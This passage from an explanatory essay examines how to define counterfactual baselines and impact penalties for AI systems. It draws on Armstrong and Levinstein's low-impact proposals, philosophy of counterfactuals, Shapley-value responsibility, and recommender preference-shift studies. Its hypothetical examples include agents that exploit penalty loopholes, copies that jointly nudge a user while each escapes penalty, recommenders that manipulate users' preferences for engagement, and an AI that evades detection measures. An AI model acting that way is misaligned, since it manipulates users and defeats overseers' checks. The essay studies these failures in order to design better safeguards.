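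This problem gets worse as the agent gets better at prediction. An agent that can't forecast next month's weather makes the same forecast whether it moves or stands still, so the weather adds nothing to the penalty. An agent with a powerful physics engine can forecast the particular storm that will follow if it moves, and the penalty then includes the storm. Designers can't solve this by limiting the agent's ability to predict, because the agent needs that ability to foresee the side effects it is supposed to avoid.

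Lindner and colleagues conclude that a more capable agent needs a more intelligent penalty. It usually doesn't matter if an agent changes the weather by moving around, but it matters if the agent causes a hurricane. Both can result from the same chaotic process, so the deviation measure has to distinguish bad outcomes from neutral ones.

News of the AI's work can have the same effect as chaos. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that people might report and discuss the mere fact that the AI did something, and this might influence economic policy or the future of AI research. If the AI can predict such effects, there may be no safe setting of the penalty, leaving the AI either to do nothing or to have a large impact.

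### Comparing forecasts instead of histories

Armstrong and Levinstein respond by comparing probabilities given $X$, the event that the AI is turned on, with probabilities given not-$X$. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people outside can't see whether it is running. The box is meant to ensure that any visible difference comes from the AI's decisions and not from its mere presence. It isn't meant to restrain the AI.

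In the election, suppose a forecaster on the morning of the vote gives Alice a 50% chance. The forecaster knows that the AI, if it is on, will make one voter's breakfast, but can't tell which way that will push him. The chance is therefore 50% with the AI and 50% without it. Compare this with an AI that campaigns for Alice, and with a forecaster who can predict what apricots will do to the voter:

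| Case | Alice's chance if the AI is on | Alice's chance if the AI is off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast, ordinary forecaster | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Campaign, ordinary forecaster | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Breakfast, near-perfect forecaster | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

In the first row, the breakfast changes who actually wins, but the measured impact is zero, which is the result Armstrong and Levinstein want.

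The comparison can't use complete descriptions of the world, because a complete description says whether the AI is on. Every such world has a probability of zero either given $X$ or given not-$X$. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world $w$ by a list of coarse variables, $V_w$, and treat worlds with the same list as equivalent. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One penalty is then the largest difference in probability for any list of values:

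$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|.$$

The proposal is to use millions or even billions of variables, as varied as possible, so that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them. The AI only estimates the variables' probabilities, so nobody has to measure them. Their definitions can also be rough. For example, the closing numbers of the stock exchange could be defined as the signal on a particular wire. It wouldn't matter if that wire carried noise in worlds with no exchange, as long as the definition was the same with and without the AI.

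A second penalty is based on what people might value. It takes a large set of utility functions and measures how much the expected value of any of them changes when someone learns whether the AI is on. If a utility function gives 100 for Alice and 0 for Bob, its expected value is 50 whether the AI is on or off, so the breakfast again has no impact.

But this penalty also takes the maximum over sets of other facts that someone might know. Suppose those facts include that the vote is otherwise tied and that apricots would make this voter choose Alice. Then turning on an AI that serves apricots raises the expected value to 100, so the breakfast counts as having a huge impact. To avoid this, the designer would have to exclude such facts, which requires knowing in advance which facts make small causes matter.

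### How much evidence would reveal the AI?

Another way to measure impact is by how detectable it is. If someone lived in London in the nineteenth century and no trace of them remains, they probably had a very low impact. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner who looks at a slice of the future, perhaps fifty years after the AI was or wasn't turned on, and tries to work out which happened.

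With access to every fact in that slice, the ideal reasoner might always find the answer. So they ask how large a random sample it would need. Let $g^\rho$ be a random sample containing a share $\rho$ of the facts, and let $b$ be the background information from before $X$. The measure is the smallest $\rho$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}'\!\left(\frac{P(g^\rho \mid X, b)}{P(g^\rho \mid \neg X, b)}\right) > 10 \quad \text{or} \quad \mathbb{E}'\!\left(\frac{P(g^\rho \mid \neg X, b)}{P(g^\rho \mid X, b)}\right) > 10.$$

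Here $P$ is the ideal reasoner's probability and $\mathbb{E}'$ is the AI's own estimate of the average. The threshold of 10 is arbitrary.

Suppose the slice contains a million independent facts. If the AI has changed the world only slightly, each fact might favour $X$ by an average factor of only 1.001, and it would take about 2,300 facts to pass the threshold. If the AI has changed it greatly, each fact might favour $X$ by a factor of 2, and four facts would be enough. The share $\rho$ is about 0.0023 in the first case and 0.000004 in the second.

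The number $\rho$ therefore falls as impact rises. Armstrong and Levinstein call it $R$, the same letter they use for their penalty, but subtracting it from the reward would punish the AI for being hard to detect. A designer would instead have to penalize a quantity that rises with impact, such as $1 - \rho$.

It might seem simpler to use Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

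$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}.$$

If $P$ gives some world a positive probability and $Q$ gives it zero, the fraction has zero in its denominator and the divergence is infinite. If $P$ is the distribution with the AI off and $Q$ is the distribution with it on, worlds in which the AI is off have positive probability only under $P$, so the divergence is infinite however little the AI does. Swapping the distributions gives the same result. Armstrong and Levinstein mention bounded divergences as a possible replacement but don't test one.

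The divergence is infinite because we applied the formula to complete worlds. If we apply it only to who wins the election, the divergence is 0 for the breakfast and about 0.51 for the campaign. For coarse variables, the divergence stays finite as long as every list of their values is possible both with the AI and without it.

They also consider comparing the general shapes of the two distributions, such as their averages, variances and peaks. A powerful AI pursuing a goal would probably change the shape by concentrating probability on a few outcomes. But they concede that an AI might produce a distribution with the right statistics even in a world it had thoroughly optimised for its own goal.

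### Where the probabilistic reply runs out

Armstrong and Levinstein set aside a causal version of this comparison for simplicity. That version would still need probabilities and coarse variables, because intervening on the AI's power switch also changes the weather.

Someone also has to choose the variables. The AI's own electricity consumption is unsuitable because it immediately reveals whether the AI is on. The whole county's consumption could work if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. But an AI that already controlled the world could set every variable to its expected value, so the variables have to reveal its influence before it gains that control. The largest-difference measure can also miss change spread thinly over many outcomes, and several AIs that each have a low impact might together have a large one.

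The third row of the election table shows the most serious limit. Armstrong and Levinstein say that their approach is easier when the AI is a poor predictor, because chaotic effects then leave the two probabilities close together. Coarse variables remove irrelevant detail, but they don't make the world less sensitive to small changes. Who wins an election is already a very coarse variable, yet a near-perfect forecaster finds a difference of 0.98 between the two probabilities.

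The AI could serve biscuits so that Bob wins the election, as he would have in the baseline. But the biscuits would also change the air pressure in Dhaka and closing stock prices in Shanghai. If the AI can predict these effects equally well, it would have to find a breakfast that leaves all the variables at their baseline values, and there may not be one.

Lindner and colleagues raise similar doubts. They agree that a system forecasting online sales should use broad totals instead of modelling each customer, but they argue that small disturbances can still show up in coarse features such as the weather. An advanced system might also benefit from changing its features to predict better, and the designer would then no longer control how coarse those features were.

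Armstrong and Levinstein offer a way to exempt some predictable effects from the penalty. Suppose the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and a random selector makes the recommendation if the AI is off. If the recommended stock beats all the others, its owners announce that the advice was good. The penalty then compares only worlds in which they make this announcement. Without the AI, such a world has a probability of one in a thousand and requires nothing stranger than a lucky guess. The AI can make the announcement much more likely without penalty, but any other change it makes is still penalized. This method works for effects that people can specify beforehand, so it doesn't cover chaotic effects.

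### Is anything true about what would have happened?

Philosophers have found the same difficulty in ordinary counterfactuals. In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Alan Hájek argues that it is wrong to say even that if someone had jumped, they would have come down, because physics leaves a minute chance that they wouldn't have. Since nearly everything has some chance of going differently, he concludes that most of our "would" claims are false.

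Hájek argues that a very high chance of an outcome isn't enough to make it true that the outcome would happen. Suppose it were enough, and take a coin that lands heads with probability 0.999999. If someone tossed it 100 million times, the first toss would land heads, and so would each of the others, so all 100 million would land heads. But the chance of that is only $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$, so by the same principle they would not all land heads. Hájek rejects the principle and keeps the rule that lets us combine the claims about single tosses. Requiring a higher chance doesn't help, because a longer series of tosses produces the same contradiction.

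The argument applies to a baseline assembled from separate answers. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 deliveries in a month, and without the assistant each would have had an independent 99.9% chance of being on time. We might say of each delivery that it would have been on time, but the chance that all 1,000 would have been is only about 37%. An evaluator who uses a month of perfect deliveries as the baseline will blame the assistant for about one late delivery that we should expect even without it.

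The problem remains even if the world is deterministic. Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington, who points out that everyday suppositions are too unspecific to put into deterministic laws. "If you had tossed the coin" leaves open how hard and at what angle. Similarly, "if the assistant had sent no message" doesn't specify which circuit failed or in which microsecond, and in a chaotic world next month's weather may depend on those details.

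Hájek also argues that ordering histories by similarity can give an absurdly specific answer. Suppose he never clicked his fingers last year. By Lewis's second rule, the closest alternative history matches the actual one for as long as possible. So if he had clicked them at some time during the year, he would have done it on the final stroke of midnight. The same reasoning would distort an estimate of an outage's effect. If the scheduling assistant had broken down for good at some time last year, then in the closest history it would have done so at the very end of December, when the breakdown could hardly affect the year's deliveries.

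He would replace similarity with chance. On his account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when

$$ch_t(C \mid A) = 1,$$

where $ch_t$ is the chance at a time $t$ shortly, but not too shortly, before A. If the chance is some lower number $p$, we can truly say only that C would have had probability $p$. "If the cup had been released, it would have fallen" is strictly false, but people can reasonably say it because the chance is so close to 1.

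Hannes Leitgeb also bases counterfactuals on chance, but requires only that the chance be very high. This keeps the claim about the cup true but gives up the rule for combining answers. Stefánsson (2017) tries to save ordinary counterfactuals by positing "counterfacts", which are basic facts about what would have happened that nothing else explains. He accepts that nobody can observe them. That may be tolerable in a theory of meaning, but a designer can't calculate a baseline from unobservable facts.

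Hájek's scepticism matters very little for a penalty computed in advance, because Armstrong and Levinstein's measures already use probabilities on both sides of the comparison and don't depend on who would have won.

### Quasi-miracles and typical histories

Lewis wanted to keep the ordinary verdicts about counterfactuals even in a world with chancy laws. His rules for deterministic worlds rely on history being unable to return to its actual course without a large miracle, but with chancy laws it could return by luck. *Chances, Counterfactuals, and Similarity* (Williams, 2007) describes a man who walks along a cliff one day and plays football the next. If he had thrown himself off, an extremely improbable series of quantum events could have put everything back as it was without breaking any law. That history matches ours almost everywhere, so Lewis's original rules imply that if the man had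 jumped, he would have played football the next day.

Lewis called such an event a quasi-miracle and held that it makes a history less similar to ours even though it breaks no law. A quasi-miracle has to be remarkable as well as improbable, as if the chance events had been coordinated to produce a pattern. Improbability alone isn't enough, since any exact sequence of a million coin tosses is as improbable as a million heads.

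Williams thinks objections by the philosopher John Hawthorne defeat this proposal. One of them resembles Hájek's coin example. If someone tossed each of an enormous number of fair coins a million times, a million heads from any particular coin would be remarkable, so on Lewis's view that coin would not land heads every time. It follows that none of the coins would, although with enough coins at least one almost certainly would.

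Another objection starts from the remarkable coincidences already in our world, such as the Sun and Moon looking the same size from Earth. If quasi-miracles make a history less similar to ours, the future would have contained fewer such coincidences than the past had I moved my leg slightly. "Remarkable" is also hard to define. Williams thinks the best definition is what fully informed people would find surprising, but that uses a counterfactual to explain counterfactuals.

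Williams replaces the remarkable with the atypical, by which he means the non-random. A sequence of fair coin tosses is random if it has the simple properties that such sequences very probably have, such as roughly equal numbers of heads and tails. His ordering keeps Lewis's second and fourth rules. The first rule is now to avoid histories that are atypical as a whole, given the actual laws, and the third is to avoid even small, local atypical events.

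If I had dropped a plate, it would have fallen, because a plate flying off sideways would be a local atypical event. The enormous set of coins is no longer a problem, because the laws lead us to expect that one of them will land heads a million times.

If coins are tossed infinitely often elsewhere in the universe, runs of a million heads will occur somewhere anyway, so a history in which my coin has such a run is no less typical as a whole. To handle this case, Williams gives extra weight under the third rule to atypical events near the place under discussion, which makes the ordering depend on what the speakers are talking about.

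Hájek objects that we could divide the universe into small regions and argue, for each one, that nothing atypical would happen there. It would follow that nothing atypical would happen anywhere, which would itself be very atypical. The objection seems weaker against Williams's final version, in which only the region under discussion gets extra weight and the first rule requires some atypical events elsewhere.

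Hájek's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose 20 heads in a row from a fair coin would be atypical but 19 would not. The ordering then implies that if the coin were to land heads 19 times in a row, the next toss would be tails. This is the gambler's fallacy, because the chance of heads is the same on every toss.

Evaluators have a more practical reason to be wary of typical histories, which leave out rare disasters that the system may have prevented or made more likely. Typical histories correctly include both results of a close election. But if a depot fire has a one-in-a-thousand chance, a forecast should give it a weight of 0.001, and an ordering that admits only typical histories gives it no weight.

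Using probabilities preserves the result in the fire example, but it doesn't settle every dispute about a particular case. Suppose Bob lost by one vote, and a capricious voter who ate apricots for breakfast swears he would have chosen Bob if he had eaten biscuits. If we hold everyone else's vote fixed, Bob would have won. On Hájek's account, we go back to shortly before breakfast, when the other votes were still open and Bob's chance of winning without the apricots was one half. It is then false that Bob would have won and also false that he would have lost.

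## What goes wrong when a learned agent's effects are spread thinly?

In the election example, one breakfast decided the result. Learned systems often influence people in much smaller steps. A recommender system, which chooses the videos or articles an app shows, may change someone's habits through thousands of choices, none of which matters much alone. This is a diffuse effect, one made of many small contributions across actions, people, copies of a program or time. A baseline that works well for a single action can give a measurement of zero for a diffuse effect, or a hundred times its real size.

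### Removing a thousand recommendations

Suppose, over a year, a recommender shows Ana 1,000 short clips she didn't search for. By the end of the year, she watches short clips for 60 minutes a day. (The numbers in this and the other worked cases are invented.) How much would she be watching if the recommender had shown her none of those 1,000 clips?

We could block each clip just before the recommender shows it and change nothing else. Ana still has the app, and its library is full of short clips because creators make what the recommender promotes to everyone else. She finds some of them herself and watches for 45 minutes a day, so the recommender's impact under this baseline is 15 minutes.

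Or we could suppose that the company never deployed the recommender. Creators then have no reason to switch from long videos to clips, and Ana watches clips for only 20 minutes a day, so the impact is now 40 minutes. The impact could even be negative. If a rival company would have filled the gap with a more aggressive recommender, Ana might have watched for 70 minutes, 10 more than she actually did.

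Lewis's rules favour the second supposition, that the launch was cancelled, though not securely. Blocking the clips one at a time preserves the actual past up to the first clip, but it takes 1,000 small breaches of natural law scattered over a year. Together they look like the kind of widespread breach that Lewis most wants to avoid. Cancelling the launch takes only one small breach, at the meeting where managers approved it, but the past then differs from the actual one for the months between that meeting and the first clip. Lewis ranks avoiding a widespread breach above preserving the past, so the world where the launch is cancelled is closer to the actual world.

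But Lewis also expects a large breach to be varied, and these 1,000 breaches are all alike. Someone could class them as a long series of small breaches, which matter less to Lewis than a shared past. The world where the clips are blocked would then be closer, and the impact would fall from 40 minutes to 15.

A single breach just before the first clip usually wouldn't combine the advantages of both. If an engineer mistypes a setting, Ana gets no recommendations, but someone would normally fix the mistake within days. Keeping the recommender off for a year takes either more breaches or a company with different plans.

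Counting interventions in a causal model doesn't resolve this either, because the count depends on how the modeller chooses the variables. Cancelling the launch takes one intervention. Blocking the clips takes 1,000 if each clip has its own variable, but only one if the model has a single variable for "shows Ana short clips".

Ana could reasonably use the 15-minute figure to decide whether to turn recommendations off. A regulator deciding whether companies should run such systems at all needs something like the 40-minute figure, which includes the effect on creators. A trial that switched the recommender off for Ana alone would miss that effect, because everyone else's recommendations would still influence creators and, through them, Ana.

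### Sixty nudges

Suppose the recommender shows Ana articles that nudge her to cancel her newspaper subscription. She will cancel after 60 nudges, and the recommender makes 100. If we remove any one nudge, 99 remain and she still cancels. By that test, no single nudge had any impact. But if we remove all 100, she keeps her subscription.

The stepwise inaction baseline with rollouts assesses nudge number $k$ by comparing a future in which the recommender stops after $k$ nudges with one in which it stops after $k-1$. These futures differ only when $k = 60$. The recommender therefore receives no penalty for the first 59 nudges, the full penalty for the 60th and none for the last 40.

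The total penalty is correct, since Ana cancelled once and the recommender is penalized once. But the 60th nudge was no stronger than the others, so an investigator who examined it would find no special fault. The recommender can also stop at 59 nudges without any penalty, leaving Ana so close to cancelling that a friend's casual remark could make her do it. The inaction baseline for the whole episode avoids the first problem, because it removes all the nudges together and attributes the cancellation to the whole set.

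The problem gets worse when the nudges come from copies of a program. Suppose 100 copies, running in different apps, each nudge Ana once at the same moment. No nudge comes 60th, so the stepwise baseline can't assign the penalty to any one of them. Each copy's baseline contains the other 99 nudges, which are still enough to make Ana cancel, so each copy has zero impact. If she instead needs all 100 nudges before she cancels, removing any one copy would keep her subscribed, so every copy has full impact.

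| Nudges needed | Impact of each copy, removed alone | Sum over 100 copies | Impact of all copies, removed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 99 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |

Philosophers call the first two rows cases of overdetermination, because there are more causes than the effect needs. The error affects penalties as well as blame. Suppose the cancellation does 500 points of harm, 60 nudges are enough to cause it, and each copy gains 2 points by nudging. Each copy predicts that the other 99 will nudge anyway, so it incurs no penalty for joining them. All 100 nudge, gaining 200 points in total and doing 500 points of harm.

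### Dividing one effect among many causes

One reply is to measure how far each nudge was from being decisive. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes a degree of responsibility that depends on the fewest other changes needed before changing a given cause would reverse the effect. If we first remove 40 of the other copies, 60 remain and each of them is decisive. A common formula gives a cause a responsibility of $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the number of other changes, so each copy gets $1/41$. That is better than zero, but the 100 shares add up to about 2.4 cancellations. The degree also ignores how many different sets of changes would work, and here the 40 copies can be chosen in an enormous number of ways.

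The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, always divides the effect exactly. *MACIE* (2025), which presents a method for explaining the behaviour of groups of agents, gives the formula

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq A \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[Y(S \cup \{i\}) - Y(S)\big].$$

Here $A$ is the set of all $N$ agents, $S$ is a group that doesn't include agent $i$, and $Y(S)$ is the outcome when only the agents in $S$ are active. The bracketed term is what $i$ adds to the group, and the fraction weights the groups so that the sum is an average over every order in which the agents could join.

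For Ana's subscription, we can find each copy's share without computing the sum. Suppose we add the 100 copies one at a time in random order. A copy changes the outcome only if it is added 60th, which has probability $1/100$, so its share is $1/100$. If Ana needs all 100 nudges, a copy changes the outcome only if it is added last, and its share is again $1/100$. In both cases the shares add up to one cancellation.

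This also corrects the incentive. When all 100 copies nudge, each loses 5 points as its share of the 500-point penalty and gains 2, so a copy scores higher by not nudging. As copies stop nudging, each remaining copy's share grows. Once only 59 still nudge, Ana keeps her newspaper and no copy is penalized.

Other properties make the Shapley value attractive for assigning responsibility. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent contributing nothing gets no share. It also discusses monotonicity, roughly the idea that an agent's responsibility shouldn't fall when we widen the outcome to include more possibilities.

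Computing the shares exactly is impractical with many agents, since 100 different agents can form $2^{100}$ groups, or about $10^{30}$. *MACIE* therefore estimates the shares from a random sample of groups. A deeper problem is that each group needs its own counterfactual, because someone has to say what Ana would have done if only those copies had been active. The Shapley value divides an impact once we have all these answers, but it doesn't determine which closest history, or which distribution, they should come from.

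It also ignores the order of events unless the investigator models it. If the nudges arrived one after another, the last 40 came after Ana had already cancelled, but the simple calculation still gives them 40% of the responsibility. Modelling the order can be done. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) reports that Ferey and Dehez applied the Shapley value to legal cases in which the damage from each person's action depends on what others did earlier, and got reasonable results.

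Each agent's share of responsibility also depends on who counts as a separate agent. Suppose Ana cancels only if a company's program and her friend both urge her to, so each is half responsible. The company then divides its program into 99 copies, each supplying a small but necessary part of the same message. All 100 agents are now necessary, so the company's share rises to 99% and the friend's falls to 1%, even though neither has behaved any differently towards Ana.

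*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) also objects that agents who contribute more to a task may get more of the blame. People don't usually think a colleague who does most of the work on a shared project deserves most of the blame when it fails.

Some philosophers doubt that a group's responsibility can always be divided among its members. According to *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Cooper argued in 1968 that a group can be to blame when no particular member is. The paper also discusses the "problem of many hands", which is how to allocate responsibility within a group that is clearly responsible.

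When one company runs all the copies, there is little reason to divide the effect among them. The copies follow the same policy, so one decision by the company produced all 100 nudges, and the natural antecedent removes them together. Shapley shares are more useful when the programs belong to different companies, each of which can truthfully say that Ana would have cancelled even without its program's nudge.

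### Many low-impact AIs

Armstrong and Levinstein worry about this kind of accumulation among low-impact AIs. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and to what they output. They call this a patch for one problem, not a principled solution, and warn that people stop patching a design when they can't think of further objections, which may happen before the design is safe.

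The same paper uses indifference to let two low-impact AIs have a large joint impact that their designers intend. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser could deflect it. A low-impact AI wouldn't aim the laser, because saving the world would be a large impact. So the designers build two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice cares only about worlds in which Bob is off, where she wants to output the correct horizontal coordinate while having a low impact. Bob cares only about worlds in which Alice is off, and he outputs the vertical coordinate.

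If Bob is off, the laser misses no matter what Alice says, so her answer has little impact. The same reasoning applies to Bob. Both are in fact on, and the laser hits the asteroid. The arrangement works only if neither finds out about the other. If Alice were a robot that could see Bob working, she would have to explain away what she saw, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect her behaviour would become undefined.

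On a natural reading, the patch doesn't help with Ana's subscription. A copy that assumes the other 99 are off predicts that a single nudge won't make her cancel. A copy that assumes they are on predicts that she will cancel anyway. Either way, it predicts no impact of its own. Indifference might stop an AI from leaving half of a harmful plan for another AI to finish, but it won't stop small effects from adding up to a harm that none of them planned.

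### A million small differences

Effects can also spread over possible outcomes, and Armstrong and Levinstein's largest-difference penalty $R$ can be tiny even when they are large. A cell is one possible list of values for their coarse variables. Suppose that probability spreads evenly over a million cells with the AI off, and over a million entirely different cells with it on. The AI has then ruled out every outcome that was possible without it. But no cell's probability changes by more than one in a million, so $R$ is only 0.000001.

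Another AI might change nothing except one candidate's chance of winning an election, which it raises from 50% to 51%. If the winner is the only variable, this AI scores 0.01, ten thousand times as much as the AI that replaced every possible future.

Total variation distance, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, adds up the changes instead of taking the largest:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{v} \big|P(v \mid X) - P(v \mid \neg X)\big|,$$

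where $v$ ranges over the cells and $X$ is the event that the AI is on. Each of the two million cells contributes one millionth, so the sum is 2 and the distance is 1, the highest possible value. Put another way, total variation is the largest change in the probability of any set of cells, whereas $R$ considers only one cell at a time.

The weakness of $R$ gets worse as the designer adds variables. A cell's probability can't change by more than the larger of its two values, and every new variable divides the cells more finely. Thirty independent fair-coin variables produce about a billion cells, each with a probability of about one in a billion. With the millions of variables that Armstrong and Levinstein want, $R$ would still detect an AI that forced one exact list of values, but it would hardly detect a change spread over many lists. They offer the formula only as one possibility and say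 that "softer" versions could also work.

Total variation is much better at detecting small effects on many people. Suppose a recommender raises the chance that each of 10,000 people will cancel a subscription from 50% to 51%, and that their decisions are independent. The total variation distance is 0.01 for any one person, about 0.08 for 100 people taken together, and about 0.68 for all 10,000. On average the recommender causes 100 extra cancellations, although nobody could tell which people cancelled because of it.

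But total variation doesn't depend on what the outcomes are. If the AI moves all the probability to cells where the air pressure in Dhaka is very slightly higher, the distance is 1, just as it would be if the cells were ones where nobody is alive. The distance also can't exceed 1, so a forecaster that can predict the chaotic effects of every action might give every action nearly the maximum score.

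Another family of measures, often called earth mover's distances, multiplies the amount of probability that shifts between outcomes by the distance it shifts, so a slight change in air pressure adds little to the total. But the designer has to specify how far apart any two outcomes are, which is the same judgement that a similarity ordering requires.

### A baseline that follows the user

An effect can build up over years without being large on any one day. If a recommender moves Ana's taste in videos by 0.05 points a day on a scale from 0 to 100, the total shift after 1,000 days is 50 points. The stepwise baseline starts each day from her taste that morning, so the measured deviation never exceeds 0.05 points.

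This needn't be a problem if the penalty is proportional to the deviation, because the penalties over 1,000 days add up to the full 50 points. But a designer who ignores deviations below 0.1 as noise will never penalise the recommender. If the designer instead squares the deviations to punish large changes more, the daily comparisons give a total penalty of 2.5, while a single comparison with Ana as she would have been without the recommender gives 2,500. A company makes a similar comparison over a longer cycle if it tests each new version only against the last one, on users whom the last one has already influenced.

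The alternative is to run the baseline from the start. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) do this for recommenders in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Their concern is that systems that maximise long-term engagement have an incentive to shift people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

Carroll and colleagues define a few "safe" preference shifts, rather than harmful ones, and treat large departures from them as suspicious. The simplest safe shift is no shift, which means comparing users' preferences with their initial ones. They call this very crude, since people's tastes change anyway and nobody wants a system that tries to keep them fixed. Their other safe shift is the "natural" one, which would ideally be how a person's preferences would develop if they could see and process all the available content. Nobody can do this, so they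 instead use the preferences that users would develop if the recommender showed them items at random.

The researchers tested the idea on simulated users, because nobody can directly observe a real person's preferences. Each user's preference was a direction, and all users started near 130°. Users chose less randomly in some regions, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. Their preferences also drifted towards what the recommender led them to expect.

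The researchers trained recommenders to maximise either immediate engagement or engagement over the long run, in each case with and without a penalty for departing from the two safe shifts. They then scored the items that users had chosen by the users' current preferences, by their initial preferences and by the preferences they would have had with random recommendations:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-recommender preferences | Sum |
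|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-run recommender without a penalty looks best if we ask users at the end, because by then it has changed what they like. Judged by their original preferences, its recommendations had about zero value. The penalty prevented most of this change in preferences but reduced engagement by about 30%.

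The penalised recommender's high sum is weaker evidence than it looks, since Carroll and colleagues trained it to maximise that same sum. They also designed the simulation so that a long-run recommender could gain from shifting preferences. They acknowledge that real recommenders won't always have that incentive and that the results may not carry over to real users.

A company couldn't read its users' preferences from a simulator, so the researchers also trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated interaction records, which contained only what users saw and chose. With this network, they estimated the sums at 8.91 instead of 6.33 for the unpenalised long-run recommender and 14.87 instead of 16.05 for the penalised one. The estimates ranked the two correctly but understated the gap between them by more than a third.

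Random recommendations also influence users. In the simulation, users who saw random items drifted away from where they started, in the opposite direction from users of the engagement-seeking recommenders. A recommender that left everyone at their starting point of 130° would therefore count as having shifted their preferences relative to the random baseline.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) also uses a baseline that runs from the start. Its proposed rule of "bounded influence" compares a person's expected preferences under a system with those under a reference policy, adds up the differences over the whole period and limits the total. A daily shift too small to notice still counts, and it counts again on every later day that it persists. In Ana's case, the differences would grow from 0.05 on the first day to 50 on the last and add up to about 25,000. The paper leaves the choice of reference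 policy open and says that cultural and developmental context affects which baseline is appropriate.

Comparing expected preferences can miss a large effect. Suppose Ana's taste would stay at 50 without a recommender, but with one it has an equal chance of ending at 0 or 100. The expected value is 50 in both cases, so the measured influence is zero. Comparing the full distributions would detect the effect.

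People also react to influence. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model some users who keep consuming content at a fixed rate and others who cut back to limit how far their opinions drift. If we forecast Ana's exposure at a fixed rate when she actually cuts back, we will count nudges she never sees.

There may be no fully satisfactory objective here. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the Markov decision process so that the person's reward function can change and the AI can influence it. The paper compares eight definitions of what the AI should aim for, and each can either permit undesirable influence or make the AI too cautious to be practical. So the trade-off isn't limited to impact penalties, and moving the baseline back to the start doesn't remove it.

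### What "without the system" removes

Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations to approximate having no recommender. A recommender has no obvious way to do nothing, because the app has to show something. A language model has the same problem, since people will interpret even a blank reply to a question. Many learned policies have no natural no-op, although a robot can stand still.

"Without the system" can mean that it produced no output, that nobody deployed it or that nobody trained it. These meanings can give different results even for the van that reached the shop at 10:00. The last row below assumes that the firm would otherwise have used last year's version of the scheduling assistant, which would have got the van there at 10:10.

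| Supposition | What stays in place | Van arrives | Impact on the delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No output | the assistant is on, and the dispatcher relies on it | 9:00 | 60 minutes later |
| No deployment | the dispatcher handles urgent orders | 9:45 | 15 minutes later |
| No training | the firm uses last year's version | 10:10 | 10 minutes earlier |

Removing the training also removes far more than one assistant. If the same model schedules vans for 500 firms, without it all 500 would have planned their mornings differently, and the roads would have carried different traffic. This is the early departure in Ana's example on a larger scale. Removing the training therefore suits a question about the model's developer better than one about a single delivery.

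The right replacement for the trained model is also unclear. An untrained network of the same size would produce nonsense, so the van might never leave the depot. Last year's version, a competitor's model, and the same model trained on different records are all more realistic.

Research on training data shows how much such details can matter. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies methods for identifying the training examples responsible for a model's behaviour. These methods often rank the examples differently. Li and colleagues argue that this is often because the methods estimate answers to different counterfactual questions, although researchers usually blame approximations. An influence is well defined only once someone has specified the behaviour to measure, the change to the training data and the process that turns this change into a different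 model.

To separate the two explanations, they used a simple classifier of clothing images whose training has a single best solution, so they could compute the counterfactuals accurately instead of estimating them. The rankings still disagreed. Removing an example gave a different ranking from increasing its weight. Updating the model by one small step gave a ranking almost unrelated to the one from training it to its new best solution after a tiny change in the example's weight.

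These experiments removed or reweighted single examples, so they are only an analogy for removing a whole training run. But if "without this image" is ambiguous even for a small classifier, "without the training" is unlikely to be clear for a large model. Training is itself a diffuse cause, since each example contributes a little to the final policy, and removing any one may change nothing a user would notice.

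### When the closest histories disagree

Even after we fix the antecedent, a diffuse effect tends to produce enormous ties. Suppose a system sends the same loan advertisement to 100 households, and 30 of them take out a loan because of it. How many of those loans would it have caused if it had sent only half the messages?

There are about $10^{29}$ ways to omit 50 of the 100 messages. If we measure closeness by the number of changed messages, the resulting histories are all equally close to the actual one. In some, the 50 omitted messages all went to households that ignored them, so omitting them prevents no loans. In others, they include all 30 that worked. On Lewis's view, we can therefore say only that the smaller mailing would have prevented between 0 and 30 loans.

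Reporting that range is honest, and it is enough if every history in the range is acceptable or none is, because the evaluator then doesn't have to choose between them. Here, though, the range covers everything from no effect to complete prevention.

Treating the tied histories as a distribution gives a better estimate. If each way of choosing the 50 messages is equally likely, the smaller mailing prevents 15 loans on average, and between 11 and 19 in about 95% of the histories. The total is fairly precise, but the outcome for any particular household is uncertain, since a household that took out a loan because of its message would have had a 50% chance of avoiding it.

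The equal weights are an extra assumption. They make sense if the system would have picked households at random, but not if it would have kept the 50 it expected to respond. In that case, the smaller mailing might have prevented hardly any loans. A similarity ordering that leaves the histories tied doesn't determine how to weight them, so the evaluator has to know how the system selects its targets.

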